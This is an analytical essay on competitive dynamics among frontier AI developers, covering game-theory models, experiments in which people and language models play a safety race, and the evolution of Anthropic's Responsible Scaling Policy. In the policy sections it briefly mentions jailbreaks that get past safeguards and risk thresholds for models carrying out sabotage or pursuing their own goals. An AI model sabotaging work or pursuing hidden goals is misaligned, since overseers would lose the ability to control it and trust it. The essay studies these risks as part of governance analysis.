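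In the middle range, a firm's choice again depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace, slowing down is the better choice. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing on earns 0.3448, so the leader races on for a gain of only 1.5%.

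Gan's model of three developers also gives discouraging results for a single cautious developer. If one developer alone adopts the slow pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. With a different prize structure, the rivals might not slow down at all.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold in the example rose at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall from 4% and 10% to 1.6% and 4%. A 5% hazard, which previously allowed either racing or pacing, would then rule out unconditional racing. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

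Patience also favors pacing if the hazard grows with the gap, because the worst dangers of a race come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect which outcomes are possible.

Starting early also matters, because under the pacing strategy a leader pauses for its rival only if safety is not too far behind. If the gap is too large, the lost growth and continued danger during the wait outweigh the benefits of pausing, so the leader keeps racing. Firms that postpone restraint until the danger is obvious may find that slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

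The weakest assumption is that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Developers disagree about how much capability current methods can control, and each has a commercial reason to favor a high estimate. Two firms could both believe they were moving slowly enough to be safe while both were above the true threshold.

### Does it help to see what rivals are doing?

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. To account for internal use before release, Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which capability stays hidden until release, after a fixed lag. A firm can then agree to pace itself but race in secret. In the example, a firm that does this for a year gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work, and it keeps most of the benefit even if its rival starts racing after finding out.

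In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With a hazard of 5% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 2.8 years. With a hazard of 4.2%, barely above the lower limit, the maximum is about seven months. These figures depend on the invented growth rates, and faster growth would shorten the maximum lag. Above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, but whenever capabilities are hidden, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race.

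Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. One way is to bring in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. They give the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that two bitter rivals run a greater risk of disaster when they know each other's capabilities. The results differ partly because teams in the 2013 model set their safety levels only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does or punish a broken promise. Those teams also learn how skilled their rivals are, so a leader knows how closely the runner-up is following, whereas firms in the pacing model learn whether a rival is going faster than it should. The prospect of being found out deters those firms from speeding up.

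A published test score can show both whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace and how strong its models are. An evaluator who confirmed the pace without publishing the models' strength might capture most of the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh describe and avoid much of the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Better monitoring of rivals' conduct can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the paper's numerical example, racing firms survive for one unit of time on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, the firms may still manage to stop together, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm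 prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the delay is below about 0.6 units, a firm is better off stopping first and counting on the other to follow.

The example is extreme, but it is a reason to be careful about partial transparency. Fudenberg and Koh also find that monitoring has a limit. With these numbers, even instant news cannot make stopping first worthwhile if each firm thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival would ever stop.

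Sharing research has a different effect from either kind of monitoring. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that publication also reaches foreign rivals.

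A developer may also reveal its progress to rivals by publishing a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a developer with verified evidence that its model has a dangerous ability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders, for example by prompting them to fix vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Developers with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this and withhold the evidence more often.

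Rewarding warnings makes both effects stronger. Over part of the range Ding studies, doubling what a developer gains from warning doubles the number of warnings. It also doubles the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. If a developer warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to warn implies that the protection outweighs the added danger. A developer that also receives an outside reward may warn even when the protection doesn't outweigh the danger.

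When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it both warned the public and advertised a technical advance. OpenAI expanded its own program of restricted access to cybersecurity models soon afterwards. Ding says that public records are not enough to establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacted to progress in mathematics. It reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

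### When customers punish unsafe products

Developers might also take more care to avoid losing business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a supply chain in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. Suppose the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation loses the agency money and damages its reputation. The provider and each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for extra safety training.

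An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand by taking business from its rivals. This benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. In the earlier models, the chance to take business from rivals made developers rush. Here it rewards safety, because each agency pays for its own accidents.

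Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency aims for almost twice as much training as the industry would choose collectively. With two agencies, each aims for about 29% more than the industry would choose.

However, more competition does not necessarily mean more safety. With five agencies, each aims for about 20% less training than with two, because its market is smaller and it has less to gain. Competitors may spend more than is best for the industry as a whole and still spend less than a more concentrated industry would.

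The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it negotiates its fee with each one separately and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose agencies pay by subscription and add their own training. If the provider captures half of the benefit, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's usefulness to the agencies, it collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would pay for more if they could do so together, but they can't when each negotiates separately.

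Making the provider liable does not necessarily increase spending on safety. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and everyone spends the same on safety as before. Adding new liability can increase safety spending, but it also reduces the profits that fund that spending.

Frontier developers are the providers in this chain, so Tsoy's more encouraging result applies mostly to their business customers. His model also covers frequent, modest failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Customers can avoid an agency whose chatbot misled them last month, but they have no track record for judging a developer on a disaster that has never happened.

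### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on the idea that good conduct is rewarded even at the frontier. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which pressures rivals to adopt similar practices.

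Amodei describes a race to the top that works partly through hiring. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that a race to the bottom is also "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

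Suppose that, in the two-developer game, a developer that tests while its rival rushes takes recruits and customers worth *t* from the rival. At a risk of 10%, both testing becomes an equilibrium once *t* reaches 22, and both rushing remains one until *t* exceeds 22.5. The recruits and customers would therefore have to be worth almost a quarter of the prize. At a risk of 30%, these thresholds fall to 6 and 10.5. A reputation for care is thus most likely to change behavior when developers are already frightened almost enough to test.

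Amodei leaves investors out of his account. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the money behind AI companies "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down. It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale make delay expensive, but they do not show that investors would punish every delay, particularly one that avoided a costly accident.

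Amodei himself concedes a more serious difficulty. The strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the rest, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". So Anthropic must spread enough good practice to make up for the time its progress takes from everyone's safety work. He believes its record justifies the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but the strategy's net effect depends on how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic and how careful they would have been.

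Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because the "top" that Anthropic is racing toward is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could copy every practice and still be unsafe, and AI development would still have sped up. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent from second place. A company in second place would have less influence, but it would also push the leader less. Amodei could reply that a much weaker company might have no influence at all, but that would justify staying close to the frontier rather than leading it.

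Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that it may mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X even if something else attracted them to the company. Rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care about X. He still expects good results in most cases, since a mistaken belief can lead rivals to adopt a useful practice. But the practice would be fragile if rivals later found that they could drop X without losing recruits.

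Better evidence would come from choices that require a sacrifice. If recruits accept lower pay to work where a safety practice is in force, or leave when a company abandons it, their stated reasons are believable. For companies, the equivalent is following a practice when doing so requires a sacrifice. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, but a company can copy the document without matching the staff, the computing power or the willingness to postpone a release. Companies that were really matching each other would run longer tests, employ larger safety teams and hold back releases when a threshold required it.

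OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra several months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, since Astra's poor alignment results were reason enough. Better evidence for the race to the top would be rivals adopting a practice soon after losing recruits or customers over it, and before a new law or a scandal gave them all the same reason to adopt it.

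Embedded evaluators may provide a clearer test. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to them unilaterally and has begun working with them. The White House has since encouraged similar steps across the industry, so if other companies adopt them, that would not by itself show that recruits or customers had forced the change. The access evaluators get would be better evidence. A company interested only in appearances could show them a finished model shortly before release, while one that was really matching Anthropic would let them see its strongest internal models early enough to change course, even if its rivals and the government had asked for less.

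## How do people and AI models behave in experimental AI races?

Researchers who model AI races assume that developers work out their payoffs and act on them, but few researchers have tested whether people in such a race do the same. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They paired the participants, told each one to act for a company seeking "technological supremacy", and paid them partly according to how well they did.

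In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Players also earn 1 unit each per round if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward has a 20% chance of being the last. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

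Playing Unsafe can hurt a player only at the end of the race, and only if it wins. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table follows an invented race of the shortest possible length, with a maximum risk of 60%.

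| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's steps so far | B's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units including the prize. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing everything, and its expected payoff is 69.4. B keeps 6.6 units, about 13 pence. If A had played Safe in the last round, the two would have tied, each with an expected payoff of 43.3. Playing Unsafe instead raised A's expected payoff by 26 units and lowered B's by almost 37. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, Unsafe would have had the higher expected payoff for A, at 49.9 compared with 36.5 for Safe.

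### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. On average, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would race.

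Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the other two is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, other traits and the influence that paired players have on each other.

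Unsafe play did not differ between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, which is hard to reconcile with theory. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts very frequent Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none above it. The model came close to the real results only after they made payoffs matter very little and added a lot of random behavior. If executives were as insensitive to their own risk as these players, making accidents more expensive for developers would change their conduct less than the theory suggests.

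### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some patterns by luck.

The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was about 0.61, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time. This estimate is for players who had just played Safe and were about level in the race. In a simpler regression that averages over all situations, the multiplier was about 2.3.

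The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives a weaker result. It allows each pair to have its own tendency to play Unsafe, and its multiplier is only 1.3. The *p*-value is 0.057, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. This method may underestimate copying, because it can treat two players who have drawn each other into Unsafe play as a pair that was always inclined that way. Copying is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

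Copying can also spread restraint, since players are more likely to play Safe just after a rival has. Similarly, developers in an assurance game have a reason to match each other's choices.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. In the fullest regression, each further step behind multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3, but only when both players had just played Safe (*p* = 0.048). The *p*-value rises to 0.113 in a version that leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. In regressions that don't separate these situations, leaders also played Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance.

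Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who like playing Unsafe will often be leading, and winners did play Unsafe more often than losers. An experiment could give randomly chosen players a head start to separate the effect of position from the habits that produced it. Without such a test, "drives" is too strong a word. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates do not establish that choices in one round cause those in the next.

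### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with the same model on both sides of each race, and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Most of the seven were fast, inexpensive versions rather than their makers' strongest models. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which feature of the race best predicted its later choices.

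| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of an Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None that stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

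GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it didn't respond to its rival as people did. Claude Opus 5 reacted to risk far more strongly than people did, playing Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This strategy is profitable when two copies of the same model play each other. At 10%, two players can expect 61.2 units each if both always choose Unsafe and 59 if both always choose Safe. At 90%, they can expect only 6.8 each if both always choose Unsafe.

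Each model also behaved more uniformly than the human participants. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. This is not very surprising, because sixty records from one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. The uniformity is still a good reason not to use a single model as a substitute for a varied group of humans.

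A model's instructions could affect its choices more than anything in the game. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk attitude had almost no connection with Unsafe play. The models were following a description in their prompt, so their choices are poor evidence of any lasting preference for safety or speed.

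It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a much older and smaller model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules were identical. It never played Unsafe in a story about technology companies, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories. The newer models may understand the game much better.

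### Adding more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. In theory, developers often race harder as their number grows, but these results are a poor test of that because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. For example, two companies that both play Safe earn 1 unit each per round, while five companies that all play Safe lose 0.2 each. Each combination of model, group size and risk level also had only ten races.

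GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time against one rival and 84% against two. Pham and colleagues could not isolate the effect of adding a rival because they had no matching two-player races. Their two-player races came from a separate set of runs, and the prompts differed from the three-player ones in length and in the payoffs they described.

The larger races give limited support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a moderately or very bold executive, it played Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position. As in the human experiment, positions were not randomly assigned, so a model that had already played Unsafe often was more likely to be in front.

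None of these races includes regulators or users. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (2025) adds both, with language models playing developers, regulators and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users trusted them conditionally than when users trusted them fully. This is surprising, because a developer that keeps its users whatever it does has less reason to be careful. Simulated players can change their behavior when only the wording changes, so this result is a weak basis for advising real users to trust developers unconditionally.

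### How far the results apply to real developers

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but gave every player a rival and an incentive to outpace that rival. Their experiment therefore shows how people behave in a race, but not how much less often they would have played Unsafe without one. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group of players who develop the same technology alone, or who earn the same prize whether they finish first or second.

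The game is also unrealistic in that disaster harms only the player who took the risk. The same is true of the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), a theoretical paper that Han co-wrote and the game builds on. A real catastrophe would also hurt the public and, as in Gan's model, every rival. Self-interested people might then be more reckless than they were in the experiment, where they bore the whole loss themselves. People who care about strangers might be more careful, because playing Safe would protect others, which it did not do in the experiment.

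The participants were also not executives. They spent about twenty minutes on the study and received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. An executive deciding on a release has months of information, a board to persuade and employees who may resign. With billions of dollars at stake, an executive might take more care than someone playing for a few pounds, or might be more determined to win. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

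### When the players work on AI

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe another kind of game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Between 2020 and 2024, they ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, with players who know the field. Teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort between projects and choose up to two other actions, such as making a treaty or stealing a rival's secrets. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system makes the story end badly for everyone.

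In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen most were training to do so. Yet no team ever delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, even though the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Company teams often worked hard to persuade governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves until the end of the game.

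The parties in these games rarely agreed to slow down. When they did, the person running the session could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes come from building trust over years and then agreeing on treaties with strict verification. Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden progress are consistent with this view.

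The people who designed and ran the game made these observations, and they had written notes on only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had no comparison group, such as teams playing without a rival. Many players came from circles already worried about AI risk, which might have made them more cautious than real executives. But they were playing roles, and the rules gave each team its own conditions for victory. Someone who would delay a dangerous system in real life might deploy it in the game because they think a technology company would. The sessions may therefore be better evidence of how people in the field expect companies to behave than of how those people would run a company themselves.

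## What became of developers' promises to stop if safety fell behind?

Teams in the Intelligence Rising games had to decide whether to delay at the end of a race, when they seemed to have the most to lose by waiting. A developer with a safety framework tries to make that decision much earlier, by promising what it will do if a model crosses a capability threshold.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, which makes the policy the best available record of how competition affects a promise to stop.

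### From threshold to pause

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set out a clear sequence of steps. One capability threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably stronger than the last one it had fully tested, meaning it had either four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated smaller improvements. Testers then tried to get versions without safety training to show the dangerous ability, because an attacker might steal the model or use prompts to get past its safeguards (a "jailbreak").

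If Anthropic's staff could not show that the model was well below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. It then needed a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected that protecting the weights alone would occupy 5 to 10% of its employees.

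If a safeguard was missing, Anthropic could use a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not protect them. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, both Anthropic employees, judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

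Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests do not prove that it is high. In such cases it has applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but it is a specific example of a written threshold leading to safety work. It did not test the promise to stop, because Anthropic could meet the standard at reasonable cost.

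### The promise of 2023 and its exceptions

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing development or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. If a model in training turned out to have already passed the next safety level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

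The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic aimed to have its tests raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. If danger began at 600 units, the alarm threshold would be 100. A model that passed at 99 would be tested again at 396 and set off the alarm there, still well short of 600.

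Anthropic allowed itself one exception based on what others did. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen its restrictions substantially if its own AI could help with defense. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not justify an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out counting rivals' models as part of the normal level of risk, saying that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

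The 2024 version had a much wider exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then invest in persuading the US government to act. If an American rival released a model that could help make bioweapons, with only weak filters, that could have been reason enough for Anthropic to weaken its own safeguards, which the 2023 wording would have required it to keep.

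This exception was also in a footnote. The opening summary described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with this promise.

Smaller revisions loosened other parts of the policy. Anthropic admitted that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed its tests to give the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin mattered more than the three-day delay, because the margin made it safe to continue training between tests. Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush.

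In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

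In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

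### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

That replacement was part of version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic no longer promised to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise in advance.

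The strength of the argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. In Gan's model, rivals partly slow down, so a single developer's caution achieves something. According to Williams and Freund, a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have prompted others to tackle the collective-action problem.

Another reason is that the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That might have falsely reassured the public. This is a good argument against letting a company decide for itself when such a promise applies, but a weaker one against the promise itself, because Anthropic could have let an outside evaluator decide.

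Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. It supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models helped with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. With uncertain findings, it had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, and policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic might also eventually need safeguards that no single company could put in place. RAND, a research organization, had concluded that security strong enough to stop top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

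The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current in December.

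| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses and propose policies to governments | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
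| Has enough access and skill for sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

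Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations, but it weakened its promises about more dangerous future models. Two future requirements became recommendations: security against state hackers and an argument that AI able to automate research is safe.

In exchange, Anthropic now discloses more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, explaining why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the company's reasoning.

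Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The nonbinding goals have therefore produced some work, although Anthropic chose this goal and graded the result itself.

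The competitor clauses are in an appendix. They cover three situations, two of which can require a delay:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
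- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

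Anthropic can therefore use a lead over its rivals as time for safety work. If it were four months ahead and rivals kept moving, it could be obliged to delay by up to about four months. This resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a firm that is ahead waits for a rival that will also show restraint.

Anthropic's promise does not require it to delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when a race to the bottom is most likely. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have models that can automate AI research, and two of the rivals can show that theirs are safe but the third cannot. Neither of the first two clauses would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and not every competitor would have a strong safety argument.

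Secrecy further weakens the clauses. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. An embedded evaluator working with several developers could supply some of that information. Without it, two developers with identical clauses could each wait for proof that the other was being careful.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. In April 2026 it added a clarification that it remains free to pause, which it could already do before it had any policy.

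### Was the promise ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause alone. He defends the change by saying he always expected an overhaul like this, because nobody could design a new form of risk management correctly at the first attempt. He describes voluntary commitments as mainly a route to regulation. They would build agreement that developers should pause under certain conditions, and governments would then enforce it. His earlier writing had recommended escape clauses for a developer whose competitors ignored the rules. He now thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely, so he puts more weight on transparency.

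Critics reply that Anthropic's staff described the policy very differently. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others say people made career decisions based on that understanding. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such complaints but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

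Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but the published text supports both sides to some extent. The opening summary of the 2024 policy could reasonably be read as a promise, but a footnote said that the promise depended on what rivals did. The commitment also mainly put Anthropic's reputation at stake, because from the start its board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the directors.

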